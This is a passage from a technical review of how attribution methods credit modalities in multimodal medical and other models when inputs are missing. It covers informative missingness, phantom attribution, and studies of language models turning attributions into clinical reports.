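Two attribution methods can share a flaw, so their agreement doesn't prove an attribution correct, although researchers sometimes cite it as support. For the text classifier in Hasić and colleagues' test, gradient times input wrongly ranked the image first in 88% of cases, and KernelSHAP did so in 60%. If both methods were run on the same inputs, they must both have been wrong in at least 48% of cases. Had the correct modality not been known, this agreement would have looked like evidence that the attributions were right.

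Testing a removal-based score by removing the input again can be circular too. Suppose the X-ray's contribution is defined as the change in the model's output when a black image replaces it. Repeating the replacement will give the same number, including any distortion the black image causes.

Hasić and colleagues point out a similar limit in one of their own tests. As they gradually corrupted one modality, its contribution fell to zero. At full corruption, the modality was identical in every input they compared, so its contribution had to be zero "by construction". They conclude that the result shows sensitivity to corruption but does not establish faithfulness.

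A removal test is more informative when the score could fail it. The test can use a different substitute from the one that produced the score, or it can check a prediction for a combination of inputs that the score did not use. In the malware detector, the separate losses for the image and the graph add up to a predicted loss of 3.7 points when both are missing, but the actual loss is 19.4. The test can also compare with real values, as Kamalov (2026) does in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* by masking parts of complete patient records and then restoring them.

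### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Deletion, restoration and user prediction all compare a model's outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests cannot establish faithfulness. They discuss explanations that language models write about their own answers, where a typical test is to edit the input and check whether the answer and the explanation still fit together.

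Parcalabescu and Frank call this self-consistency. They consider it necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a network could produce its answer and its explanation through separate parameters and still keep the two consistent. When they compared existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave different results for the same models. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the input words' Shapley values for the answer with those for the explanation. They say that it, like the existing tests, measures only self-consistency.

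The argument also applies to modality contributions. Two networks could solve the exclusive-or task in different ways, one by comparing the text with the image and the other by looking up the answer in a stored table. If they give the same output for every input, including the substitutes, their Shapley values and deletion results will be identical, and no test on outputs alone can tell them apart.

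Javadov and colleagues respond by making claims only about a model's behavior, not its internal computation. They define "behavioral faithfulness" as agreement between a model's stated dependence on a modality and what happens when someone removes or restores that modality. Their study concerns models' reports about themselves, but the same standard suits contributions that a researcher calculates.

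For the doctor with the misfiled X-ray, only the network's behaviour matters, because removing the image changes the prediction by the same amount whether the network compares its inputs or looks them up. Behavioural tests give weaker support for predictions about untested inputs, since two networks can agree on every tested case and differ on others. They also cannot support claims about what happens inside a model, such as Wu and colleagues' account of visual evidence turning into language. To test those claims, researchers must change the network's internal activity and check whether the output changes as the account predicts.

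## What if a modality's absence predicts the answer?

When a clinician skips a test because she expects a normal result, the missing result can help predict the patient's outcome. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, suggests that a missing cholesterol measurement may be an even better sign for a patient's heart than a low reading. He also cites a study in which, for many common laboratory tests, when the test was ordered predicted death within three years better than the result did.

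Software can also make an input's absence predictive. The data behind MoDN came from a questionnaire in which each question depended on earlier answers, producing more than 200 different sets of questions. Trottet and colleagues warn that a model can learn from the selection of questions a child was asked instead of from the answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 100 sick patients and 100 healthy ones. All the sick patients have an X-ray, but 80 of the healthy ones do not, because their doctors saw no need for it. A patient without an X-ray is then certain to be healthy. Of the 120 patients with an X-ray, 100 are sick, so the probability that such a patient is sick is 100/120 ≈ 0.83.

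A model can therefore predict well without using the image. The rule "sick if there is an X-ray" is right for 180 of the 200 patients. The table shows how the same rule performs at hospitals with different habits.

| Hospital | Sick patients with an X-ray | Healthy patients with an X-ray | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 90% | 0.90 |
| X-rays everyone | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% | 0.50 |
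| Reversed pattern | 20 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 10% | 0.10 |

The reversed pattern is possible because some measurements are impractical for patients in a critical state (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019, *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*). At that hospital, every patient without an X-ray is sick, and a patient with one is sick with probability 20/120 = 0.17.

### How the X-ray gets the credit

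Suppose a model has learned only this rule, and its training data used a blank image wherever an X-ray was missing. For a patient with an X-ray, it predicts a risk of 0.83. Replacing the X-ray with a blank image lowers the prediction to 0, so the X-ray's leave-one-out score is 0.83. The score correctly describes how the model responds to the deletion, but a doctor would probably take it as evidence from the image. If she ordered the X-ray because she suspected the illness, she would be mistaking the effect of her own suspicion for independent confirmation.

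Swapping in X-rays from other patients would expose the problem. An X-ray is still present, so the prediction stays at 0.83 and the X-ray's score is zero. Swapping measures only the effect of the X-ray's content, whereas deletion also includes the effect of its presence.

The effects of an X-ray's presence and its content can also cancel out. The X-ray's presence multiplies the odds of sickness by 5, because all sick patients have one but only a fifth of healthy patients do. Suppose the image shows clear lungs, which are five times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones, both overall and among those with X-rays. This finding divides the odds by 5, which returns the risk to 50%. Since the average risk is also 50%, the X-ray's total contribution measured from that average is zero.

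### What happened when the pattern was reversed

Swamy and colleagues tested MultiModN, their sequential fusion model, on this problem. They removed one modality from the hospital data in one class only, at rates of 0%, 10%, 50% and 80%. They trained MultiModN and a parallel fusion model on each version, then tested both on complete data and on data where the modality was missing in the other class instead.

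When the task was to diagnose an enlarged heart and the rate was 80%, parallel fusion's AUROC fell to 0.385 on the reversed data, which is worse than guessing. MultiModN's fell by only about 10%. The two models did not differ significantly on complete test data, so parallel fusion's drop came from the reversal and not simply from having less training data. The results for an enlarged cardiomediastinum followed the same pattern.

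Parallel fusion fills in neutral values for a missing modality. A real embedding would almost never match those values exactly, so the network can learn to treat them as a sign that the modality is missing. But 0.385 is well above the 0.10 that the rule in the worked example would score, so the model probably also used real evidence from the inputs.

### Does skipping a modality remove the bias?

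Swamy and colleagues attribute MultiModN's robustness to skipping, which leaves no filler values for the model to learn from.

The encoder can still learn from the modality's presence. In the worked example, the X-ray encoder trains only on patients with an X-ray, 83% of whom are sick. Training rewards accurate predictions after each step, so the encoder can reduce its errors by pushing the state towards sickness whenever it runs, whatever the image shows. If the model started everyone at 50% and learned nothing else, it would predict 83% for patients with an X-ray and 50% for the rest. That ranks patients in the same order as the simple rule, so the model's AUROC at the reversed hospital would also be 0.10. This is an inference from how the model trains, not an experimental finding.

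Groenwold's simulation provides some indirect support. He generated 20,000 artificial patients, about half of whom lacked one measurement, mostly those at lower risk. One of his models learned only from patients with the measurement, as the X-ray encoder does. When he applied it to new patients who all had the measurement, its predicted risks were too high by 0.10 on average, in a population where about 34% had the outcome. Its AUROC was 0.663, the same as a model built on complete data, because it had only one predictor and raising everyone's predicted risk did not change their ranking. MultiModN's AUROC on complete data therefore cannot rule out a similar shift in predicted risk. Comparing its average predicted risk with the true rate would be a better check.

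A model can also use the fact that an input is missing without filler values. *Missing data and prediction* (Mercaldo and Blume, 2018) describes pattern submodels, where a separate model is trained for each combination of available inputs, using only patients with that combination. In the worked example, the submodel for patients without an X-ray would predict a risk of zero for everyone.

MultiModN's own result is the best evidence against a strong push, since a large bias in the encoder should have lowered its performance by more than 10% when the pattern reversed. Trottet and colleagues also report that FedMoDN, which skips missing variables too, withstood systematic recording bias in synthetic data. But a version they trained to predict only after the last variable, instead of after each one, did worse than a conventional network once a moderate share of the test variables was hidden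 at random. Skipping missing variables was therefore not enough on its own, even when the gaps were random.

A small loss of performance when modalities are missing also doesn't make a model the better choice. When Mohapatra and colleagues removed 40% of modalities at test time on MM-Fi, MultiModN's macro-F1 fell by 0.11, to 0.29. The parallel model MBT's fell by 0.25, to 0.52, which was still higher than MultiModN's score with nothing missing.

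A more direct test of skipping would be to give MultiModN's X-ray encoder randomly chosen X-rays and see whether the average predicted risk rises above the true rate.

### The case for using absence

Many statisticians recommend giving the model a missingness indicator, an extra input that is 1 when a value is missing and 0 when it is present. Josse and colleagues prove that replacing missing values with a constant, such as the mean, can lead to the best possible predictions if the missingness is uninformative and a sufficiently flexible model has enough data. They recommend adding indicators when missingness is related to the outcome.

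*The Missing Indicator Method* (2022) shows that a missing-value indicator in a linear model captures the difference in average outcome between patients whose value is missing and those whose value is present. In the worked example, that difference is 0 − 0.83 = −0.83. Some decision-tree software, including the widely used XGBoost, can also use absence without an indicator, by splitting patients according to whether a value is missing.

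If adding missingness indicators improves predictions, that does not prove that absence is informative. *Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) compared methods on 19 datasets and found that indicators helped even when values were missing completely at random.

Groenwold's simulation shows both the benefit and the risk. The table compares the AUROC of two models trained on data with informative gaps. One uses an indicator, and the other uses imputation, which fills each gap with a plausible value drawn from a statistical model.

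| Gaps in the new data | Indicator | Imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as in training | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| None | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Random half of patients | 0.541 | 0.663 |

With the same pattern of gaps, the indicator model does better than one with complete data (0.663), because the gaps also reflect an unrecorded risk factor. With random gaps, it does little better than guessing. The 0.663 for imputation with random gaps is probably too favourable, since the imputation method used the outcome, which is unknown when predicting in practice.

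In *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022) simulated data in which the chance of a value being missing depended on the outcome itself. If values could also be missing when the model was in use, adding a missingness indicator gave better predictions than complete data did. But the indicator made the model underestimate the average risk if it required complete data in use. This is probably because values were missing more often for patients with the outcome, so the model had learned to associate complete records with lower risk.

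Sisk and colleagues cite Sperrin and others, who argue that the usual advice on missing data relies too much on the needs of causal and descriptive research, which matter less for prediction. But they warn that missingness indicators rely on a stable pattern of missingness, which they consider generally doubtful in routine health records.

### When is each policy right?

A missingness indicator makes sense when the model will be used in the same setting that produced its training data, missing values will be allowed, and staff will keep ordering tests for the same reasons. Using the model can change those reasons. Groenwold points out that once doctors know a cholesterol test is informative, they may order it for different patients. He expects a smaller change if the model runs in the background of a record system than if doctors fill in a score chart, which shows them which inputs matter.

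Keeping absence out of the prediction is safer when the model will move between hospitals with different habits or equipment. If a clinic has no X-ray machine, the rule in the worked example would classify every patient there as healthy. Swamy and colleagues designed MultiModN with such clinics in mind, but they accept that absence is sometimes a valid input. In their data from an online course, a week with no recorded exercises means the student attempted none.

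In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) recommend multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times, for gaps in the development and validation data if the model will run only on complete records. Sisk and colleagues advise against missingness indicators in this case if missingness depends on the outcome. If the model will accept gaps, Tsvetanova and colleagues say that development and validation must use the same imputation method. Otherwise, validation can give a misleading estimate of how well the model will work in practice.

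Recording which values are missing is useful even if the model does not use this information. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies hospitals that differ only in how data go missing. It shows that if missing values are marked, the problem reduces to covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the same input still implies the same risk. If they are not marked, the best linear model from one hospital can do arbitrarily worse at another than always predicting the average. The worked example is harder than covariate shift, because having an X-ray implies a risk of 0.83 at one hospital and 0.17 at the other.

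### Recent work on multimodal models

Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, chose to use a modality's absence as information. They studied 20,000 patients in MIMIC-IV with up to four modalities: structured records, chest X-rays, discharge summaries and radiology reports. Among patients with all four, 20.7% returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the rest. The association is real but much weaker than the one in the worked example.

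Their model weights each modality according to which ones are available. After training, it also corrects its predictions using the average error for each pattern of availability. Adding the availability-based fusion raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.735 for readmission and from 0.870 to 0.904 for death within 90 days, more than adding either of the model's other two components did. But this step also replaced simply joining the features with an attention network, so the information carried by which modalities are missing may not explain the whole gain. They have yet to test the model when modalities are missing at random or for non-clinical reasons, which is where Groenwold's indicator model failed.

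*Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities* (2025) instead treats the association as a bias to remove. According to the paper, hidden factors such as demographics and how hospitals acquire data affect which modalities are available for a patient.

Current benchmarks give little help in choosing between these approaches. *MuteBench* (2026) compares six fusion models but uses the same distribution of missingness in development and evaluation, so it cannot show what happens when the pattern reverses. *MissBench* (2026) removes some modalities more often than others, which is different from removing the same modality more often in healthy patients than in sick ones.

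## Do absent modalities receive credit?

An attribution method can credit a brain scan with lowering a patient's predicted risk even if she has never had one. The model receives a substitute for the missing scan, and the method may treat that substitute like any other input. Kamalov calls this credit phantom attribution, and measured it in a model that predicts whether people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months.

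### Hiding tests that patients really had

The data came from ADNI, a research study of Alzheimer's disease. Kamalov used the 307 participants with complete records for six modalities, 91 of whom developed dementia in that time. Any clinic can supply cognitive tests and demographic facts, so Kamalov never hid these two modalities. The other four are expensive: MRI; amyloid PET, which shows protein deposits in the brain; spinal-fluid tests; and a genetic test for APOE, a gene that affects Alzheimer's risk. Kamalov hid these four in every combination, which gives 15 patterns with at least one modality missing, and then restored the hidden data to see how the prediction changed.

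The model is a transformer that reads one token per modality. Kamalov compared five ways of handling a gap:

- Mean imputation replaces each missing value with its average in the training data.
- Multiple imputation draws 20 plausible sets of values, based on the modalities the patient does have, and averages the 20 predictions.
- A placeholder is a learned vector that stands for one particular missing modality.
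- Token removal leaves the modality out of the sequence, with nothing in its place.
- An indicator adds a flag for "missing" to mean imputation.

Kamalov then calculated each modality's Shapley value, φₖ. Phantom attribution mass is the absent modalities' share of the total, ignoring signs:

phantom attribution mass = Σ |φₖ| over the absent modalities ÷ Σ |φₖ| over all modalities

Suppose a patient has no PET scan, and the Shapley values are +0.20 for cognitive tests, +0.10 for MRI, +0.08 for spinal fluid, −0.06 for PET, +0.04 for the genotype and −0.02 for demographics. The absolute values add up to 0.50, so the phantom attribution mass is 0.06 / 0.50 = 12%. If the genotype were missing too and the values stayed the same, the mass would be (0.06 + 0.04) / 0.50 = 20%. The mass is a share of the total, so it doesn't show how far the absent modality moved the prediction. The same −0.06 would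 be 60% if the absolute values added up to 0.10.

### How much credit went to missing tests?

The table gives averages over the 15 patterns for both kinds of average reference. The "mean reference" is the prediction for an all-average input, and the "background reference" is the average prediction over real training patients.

| Method | AUROC with gaps | Phantom mass, mean reference | Phantom mass, background reference |
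|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.178 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.892 | 0.207 | 0.226 |
| Placeholder | 0.893 | 0.197 | 0.135 |
| Token removal | 0.895 | 0.190 | 0.131 |
| Indicator | 0.897 | 0.118 | 0.117 |

With the background reference, modalities that the model never received got between 12% and 23% of the credit. Their share grew with the number of absent modalities, from 5% to 10% with one absent to 28% to 45% with all four absent. These shares are smaller than an equal split among all six modalities would give, which is 17% for one absent modality and 67% for four.

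Kamalov had expected the placeholder and token removal to give absent modalities little or no credit, because neither fills the gap with invented measurements. But the indicator gave absent modalities the least credit on average, although its lead over these two methods could be due to chance, judging by the background reference.

A missing PET scan received the most credit under every method, from 7% to 21% when it was the only missing input, and a missing genotype received the least, at 2% to 3%. The ranking was similar when inputs were compared by how much restoring their hidden data changed the prediction. Restoring the PET scan had the largest effect, changing the predicted risk by at least ten percentage points in 26% to 43% of cases, while restoring the genotype did so in 3% to 10%.

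### Why mean imputation scores zero

When a missing PET scan is replaced with the mean and the reference also uses the mean, the scan's Shapley value must be zero. Adding the "scan" replaces an average value with the same average value, so the prediction can't change. Mean imputation therefore appears to solve the problem completely under the mean reference, but only because the substitute matches the reference.

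Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, prove the same result for linear regression with one input. The Shapley value is the slope times the difference between the patient's value and the average, so it is zero when the patient's missing value is replaced with the average.

This zero can hide a real effect. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.50 if the amyloid level is above a cutoff and 0.10 if it is below, 40% of patients are above the cutoff, and the average level is below it. The model then gives every patient without a scan a risk of 0.10, as if the scan had been negative. The mean reference is also 0.10, so PET gets no credit. The background reference is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.26, so PET gets −0.16. The background reference is more useful here because it shows that the model treats a missing scan as evidence of lower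 risk. Kamalov recommends it as the default, and considers a phantom attribution mass uninterpretable unless its reference is stated.

### Is the credit always a mistake?

A value substituted for a missing input can contain legitimate information. If 40% of the patients at a memory clinic have high amyloid levels, a good prediction for someone without a scan should reflect that 40% chance. Multiple imputation can refine the estimate using the patient's spinal-fluid results, which also measure amyloid. In the study, missing data lowered AUROC only slightly, from about 0.91 to between 0.88 and 0.90.

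An explanation is mislabeled when it credits imputed data to the missing modality. If the spinal fluid suggests high amyloid and the imputed PET scan repeats it, the explanation may show both modalities raising the risk. A doctor would then count two tests that agree, although the patient had only one.

Kamalov offers a different explanation for the placeholder and token removal. Those versions can detect that a modality is missing, and in ADNI a missing PET scan or spinal-fluid test may itself be informative. But the models learned from patients with complete records, and the training removed modalities at random, so a missing scan was unrelated to the outcome in the training data and the models could not learn what it means in practice.

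The reference may instead be responsible for the credit. Suppose a patient's spinal fluid strongly suggests amyloid, and the PET scan is missing. With the placeholder, the model relies on the spinal fluid and predicts a risk of 0.65. The background method inserts PET results from other patients, many of them negative, and the average prediction is 0.50. The missing PET scan then gets +0.15 for this step, although all the evidence came from the spinal fluid. Kamalov notes that an attribution method could help separate these effects by taking the observed modalities into account instead of substituting for the absent ones independently.

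Absent inputs can also receive credit when their absence has no meaning. Vo and colleagues deleted values at random from a dataset of Californian house prices and trained XGBoost without filling the gaps. With 40% of the values deleted, a missing income raised the model's output by up to 1.6, and a missing latitude or longitude lowered it by up to 1.2. These were among the largest effects in the model.

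One way to remove phantom attribution is to use the same substitute for an absent modality in both the reference and the prediction. "Adding" that modality then changes nothing, so it gets exactly zero credit. Kamalov's description of the Shapley calculation includes this rule, but the results in the table are possible only if the calculation filled the left-out modalities with average or background values instead.

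Giving an absent modality zero credit can hide the effect of its absence when that absence is informative. In the earlier example of a hospital where every sick patient has an X-ray, a patient without one has a predicted risk of zero. If the reference also lacks an X-ray, its predicted risk is zero too, so the explanation would show nothing that lowered her risk, even though the missing X-ray was the only reason it was zero. A separate entry for "no X-ray taken" would show the effect without crediting an image that doesn't exist.

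### Filling gaps also distorts averages

Imputation can give a modality too little credit as well as too much. If a hospital replaces every missing PET result with the average result, PET has little or no measured effect for those patients, so its average importance across all patients can fall simply because fewer people had the scan.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, measured how serious this can be. They used records from American Alzheimer's centres to predict a cognitive test score from nine features, with Shapley values that measured each feature's effect on accuracy. They kept 300 complete records and deleted three features from each of three further groups, about 11,300 people in all. For a neural network, the squared error of the Shapley values rose from 7.1 with the 300 complete records alone to 21.5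 when they added the other records and filled the gaps with averages. The added records also made the Shapley values less accurate for two of the other three models.

Li and colleagues avoid imputation with a method called FUSHAP:

1. Estimate the Shapley values from the small complete sample.
2. Calculate how much each complete record pulls that estimate up or down.
3. Train a simple model to predict this pull from the outcome and the features that an incomplete site did record.
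4. Compare the average predicted pull at the larger site with that in the small sample, and correct the estimate by a weighted amount of the difference.

This reduced the neural network's error to 1.8. The method requires features to relate to the outcome in the same way at every site once certain recorded features are accounted for, so it includes a test to exclude sites that don't fit. Because it estimates a feature's average importance, it can't show a doctor how much a missing scan affected one patient's prediction.

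An imputation method that gives better predictions does not necessarily give better attributions. When Vo and colleagues deleted 40% of the housing data, missForest, a method based on decision trees, led to a smaller prediction error than DIMV, a statistical method (0.239 compared with 0.268). But the Shapley values from missForest were further from those calculated with complete data (an error of 0.093 compared with 0.067).

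### From attributions to clinical reports

The second half of Kamalov's study examined how language models turn these contributions into reports for doctors. Four models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three sizes of the open-weight Qwen2.5, wrote 51,200 reports on 40 of the participants. Each model received the predicted risk, its uncertainty, the modality contributions (including any phantom credit), a few measurements and a list of the observed modalities.

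There were four formats. The first asked for free prose and didn't mention that anything was missing. The second named the missing modalities. The third used a template with a field for missing modalities and another for the expected effect of obtaining each one. The fourth added an automatic check, which returned false claims to the language model for up to three rounds of revision.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the Qwen models together and the second is for Claude.

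| Format | Missing modalities acknowledged | Claims that cite a missing modality as evidence | Correct claims about the value of a missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, gaps not named | 48% / 90% | 2.06% / 0.97% | 39% / 17% |
| Prose, gaps named | 88% / 88% | 0.09% / 0.01% | 27% / 6% |
| Template | 85% / 95% | 0.16% / 0.14% | 41% / 82% |
| Template with checks | 84% / 95% | 0.23% / 0.00% | 69% / 99.9% |

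Naming the missing modalities made the biggest difference to the Qwen reports, nearly doubling how often they acknowledged a missing modality and almost eliminating false evidence. The 2.06% in the first row is a share of individual claims, and a report contains many. In a sample that another language model read in full, 17.5% of the Qwen reports in this format cited a missing modality as evidence. One report in a different format treated the missing MRI, PET scan, spinal-fluid test and genotype as reassuring negative findings.

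When the gaps were not named, the largest Qwen model made this mistake in 4.4% of claims, compared with 0.6% for the smallest. The larger model's reports were more specific and named more modalities, which gave it more chances to cite the wrong ones.

Phantom attribution in the prediction model also made false evidence more likely in the Qwen reports. Kamalov found that the odds of a false claim doubled for each unit of phantom attribution mass. But one unit is the entire range from 0% to 100%, so an increase of ten percentage points would raise the odds by only about 7%.

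### Should the patient have the missing test?

A claim about a test's value was correct if it matched what happened after Kamalov restored the hidden data. For example, the claim that a test "would change the prediction" was correct if the predicted risk moved by at least ten percentage points. The language models had no good basis for these claims, because nothing in their input showed how the prediction model would respond to a new result.

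In 71% of cases, the Qwen models reported that a missing test would change the prediction, but it did so in only 26%. Always answering that the test would make no difference would have been right about 74% of the time, compared with 69% for the Qwen models with automatic checks.

Kamalov concludes that Claude made the opposite mistake and overstated how sufficient the available evidence was. Javadov and colleagues found the same mistake when vision-language models predicted how a missing input would affect their own answers. The published counts suggest otherwise for Claude, implying that about 456 of its claims wrongly predicted a change and only about 91 wrongly predicted no change.

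Those counts also leave out about 385 of the Claude claims used in the accuracy figures, and the totals match only if nearly all of those 385 were scored as wrong. If they were vague statements, such as "a PET scan may help", Claude's accuracy of 6% or 17% in free prose is less alarming than it looks.

The 99.9% for Claude with automatic checks may not show that Claude can judge the value of a test. The check compares each claim with the effect of restoring the hidden data, and the study scores the claim the same way, so Claude could reach a high score just by accepting the corrections. The check also requires the result of the missing test, which a clinic doesn't have. Kamalov suggests running the prediction model on hypothetical results instead. A report could then give the risk as, for example, 35% now, 60% after a positive scan and 25% after a negative one.

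### What the automatic checks missed

The checks depended on another language model to split each report into separate claims, but it missed most claims about whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. In a sample of the Qwen reports, it found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a stronger language model found 8,615 about direction alone.

In 27 of 50 Qwen reports, at least one claim gave the wrong direction or misstated a fact about the patient, such as their sex. The automatic checks flagged none of these errors. Claude Fable 5.1 marked them, and a memory-clinic physician reviewed and confirmed every annotation.

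Kamalov therefore measured direction errors again with two Claude models as judges. The judges found that 12% to 14% of the direction claims in the Qwen reports contradicted the contributions, and the automatic checks hadn't lowered this rate. Only two of 4,228 direction claims in the Claude Sonnet reports were wrong. The evidence that the judges are reliable is thin, because it comes from 24 of the 50 annotated reports and one of the judges had drafted those annotations. All 24 were Qwen reports, so nobody checked how accurately the Claude judges assess reports by another Claude model.

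Some reports also declared a modality missing when the patient had it, an error that Kamalov had not planned to look for but found in the annotations. This happened in at least 3.0% of the Qwen reports on complete records, compared with 0.2% of those on incomplete records. Asking the models to name missing modalities made the error more common. It never occurred with the template, where the models could enter "none".

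Hidden tests seem to be a fair stand-in for tests that patients never had, at least for this part of the study. When the prompt did not name the missing data, Qwen's free-prose reports acknowledged 44% of the gaps for 60 people whose records really were incomplete, and 50% when the same patterns of data were hidden.

### CERD: reconstructing what is missing

Kamalov's results suggest separating real evidence from substitutes inside the model, before anyone tries to explain its predictions. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CERD*, attempt this with a model that marks each modality as observed or generated and produces its own modality contributions. It works as follows:

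1. An encoder turns each observed modality into a series of tokens.
2. For each missing modality, a generator produces substitute tokens from the patient's observed modalities. Two patients with the same gap therefore get different substitutes.
3. The model adds one learned vector to all observed tokens and another to all generated tokens, as a mark of where they came from.
4. A self-attention layer lets the tokens of all modalities exchange information, and a mixture of experts processes the results. The model then averages the tokens at each modality's positions into one feature.
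5. Separate branches make predictions from these features. With four modalities there are 11 branches: one for each modality, one for each of the six pairs, and one for all four together.
6. The model weights the branches and adds up their predictions.

A branch's weight depends on three things. The first is reliability, which is 1 for an observed modality and a learned number between 0 and 1 for a generated one. A pair uses the square root of the product of its two reliabilities, and the global branch uses the average of all four. The second is confidence, which is 0 if the branch gives every diagnosis the same probability and 1 if it gives all the probability to one. The third is a learned constant for each branch. The model multiplies the three factors and rescales the results so that the weights add up to 1:

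p(c) = Σ w_b × p_b(c), summed over all branches b

Here p_b(c) is branch b's probability for diagnosis c, and w_b is its weight. The model calculates the contributions by dividing each branch's term equally among the modalities assigned to that branch.

Suppose there are only two modalities, an observed MRI scan and generated genetic data:

| Branch | Weight | Probability of the diagnosis | Weight × probability | To MRI | To genetics |
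|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Genetics | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Pair | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Global | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The contributions add up exactly to the predicted probability, 0.74. As shares, they are 65% for MRI and 35% for genetics.

### How well does it predict?

Wan and colleagues tested CERD on two datasets. For 2,116 ADNI participants, it distinguished normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease using MRI, genetics, clinical assessments and biological samples. Only about half of them had genetic data. For 3,000 participants in ABCD, a study of adolescent development, it classified the severity of ADHD. Most of those records were complete, so the researchers removed modalities at random from about 30% of participants.

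| Dataset | Measure | CERD | Best of six other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | Accuracy | 65.7% | 64.8% |
| ADNI | Macro-F1 | 64.6% | 63.6% |
| ADNI | AUROC | 0.811 | 0.798 |
| ABCD | Accuracy | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| ABCD | Macro-F1 | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| ABCD | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.729 |

Several of these leads are no larger than the spread between CERD's three training runs. CERD's advantage was clearer when Wan and colleagues removed modalities from complete ADNI records at test time. Its macro-F1 was 5.9 points higher than the next-best model's with one modality missing and 5.0 points higher with two missing.

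Distinguishing observed from generated data contributed little to macro-F1. Removing the marks and reliability scores lowered it by 0.6 points on ADNI and 0.8 on ABCD, less than the spread between runs. Replacing the generated tokens with zeros lowered it more, by 1.7 points on ADNI and 2.4 on ABCD.

### Does CERD credit the right source?

The sum in the example is exact, but it adds up branches, and a branch named after a modality doesn't depend on that modality alone. Self-attention mixes the tokens before the genetics branch receives its feature, so the positions reserved for genetics, where that feature comes from, may also contain information from the MRI scan. The branch could therefore base its prediction mostly on the scan, and CERD would still credit genetics. Wang and Shang gave the same warning about the gate weights in their film model.

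For a generated modality, the problem starts earlier, because the generator has no genetic data from the patient. Everything specific to her in the "genetic" tokens comes from her other modalities. The 0.26 credited to genetics in the example is phantom attribution by Kamalov's definition.

Wan and colleagues compared two goals for training the generated tokens. One required the tokens to match the real ones closely, and the other required only that they point in the same overall direction. Requiring a close match led to worse predictions, with a macro-F1 of 61.7% on ADNI compared with 64.6% for the looser goal. The final model uses the looser goal, so its tokens for a missing MRI scan are better understood as features that help with the diagnosis than as an estimate of what the scan would show.

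In the first of two checks on the contributions, Wan and colleagues took people with complete records and hid one modality at a time from the model. Each modality's contribution fell when the model had to generate that modality. Genetics fell from 27.5% to 16.8% on ADNI, and behaviour and environment fell from 34.6% to 25.5% on ABCD. But a generated modality has a reliability below 1 by definition, which lowers the weight of its branches unless their confidence or the other weights change enough to compensate, so a fall is close to guaranteed. The result shows that the formula works as designed, and also that genetics still got about a sixth of the credit on ADNI when the model had no genetic data.

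A missing modality's contribution could be zero only if the global branch had no effect, because that branch always gives a quarter of its term to each of the four modalities, whether or not they are present.

The second check compared the contributions with Shapley values from two separately trained classifiers. All three methods identified the same modality as most important in each dataset. This is some evidence that those modalities are useful for the tasks, but the Shapley values describe different models, so they can't show whether CERD's own credit is correct.

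CERD's contributions also have no sign. If the genetics branch in the example gave the diagnosis a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.6, its output would count against the diagnosis, but its term would still add 0.01 to the genetics contribution.

A better test would use people with complete records and replace each person's MRI scan with someone else's. If the genetics branch's prediction changed, some of its credit would belong to the scan. Retraining the model with self-attention between modalities blocked would show how much its accuracy depends on mixing them. Without such tests, CERD's contributions show how the model weights its branches but only loosely indicate which modalities the evidence came from.

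### Starting from a learned prior

*Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts sentiment in video clips from text, sound and images, and handles missing modalities without generating them. When none of the three is available, the model outputs a prior, a default prediction learned during training. To train this prior, the researchers hid every modality in about 1% of the training examples selected for masking.

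The prior is a natural reference for Shapley values. Kong and colleagues run the whole model on all eight sets of modalities, including the empty set, marking the omitted modalities as unobserved. If a clip has no sound, adding the sound modality leaves the input unchanged, so its Shapley value is zero. This zero reflects how the model handles sound that is really missing, because training included clips without sound, whereas Kamalov's zero arose because two averages happened to coincide.

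The model also has a built-in decomposition. It predicts sentiment strength by adding a weighted term for each available modality and a small term for interactions, and an absent modality has a weight of zero. The terms add up exactly to the prediction, but they have the same weakness as CERD because the model calculates them after the modalities have exchanged information through attention. The term for text may therefore include evidence from the speaker's voice.

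The weights are also a poor guide to how much of a modality is left. When Kong and colleagues raised the hidden share of the text from 10% to 90%, the text's average weight rose slightly, from 0.531 to 0.548. They caution that the weight is not a calibrated estimate of reliability.

A learned prior isn't necessarily a typical prediction either. With every modality hidden, the full system has a macro-F1 of 0.148, the score for answering "negative" every time, although half of the test clips are positive. This is probably because training gave extra weight to the rarer classes and a later adjustment favoured "negative". Contributions to a "positive" prediction therefore start from a probability below 50%, and the observed modalities get credit for making up the difference.

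## Does credit move away from a corrupted input?

A robust model should rely less on a corrupted input, such as a blurred or misfiled X-ray. Whether or not it does, a faithful attribution should show how much the model relied on that input.

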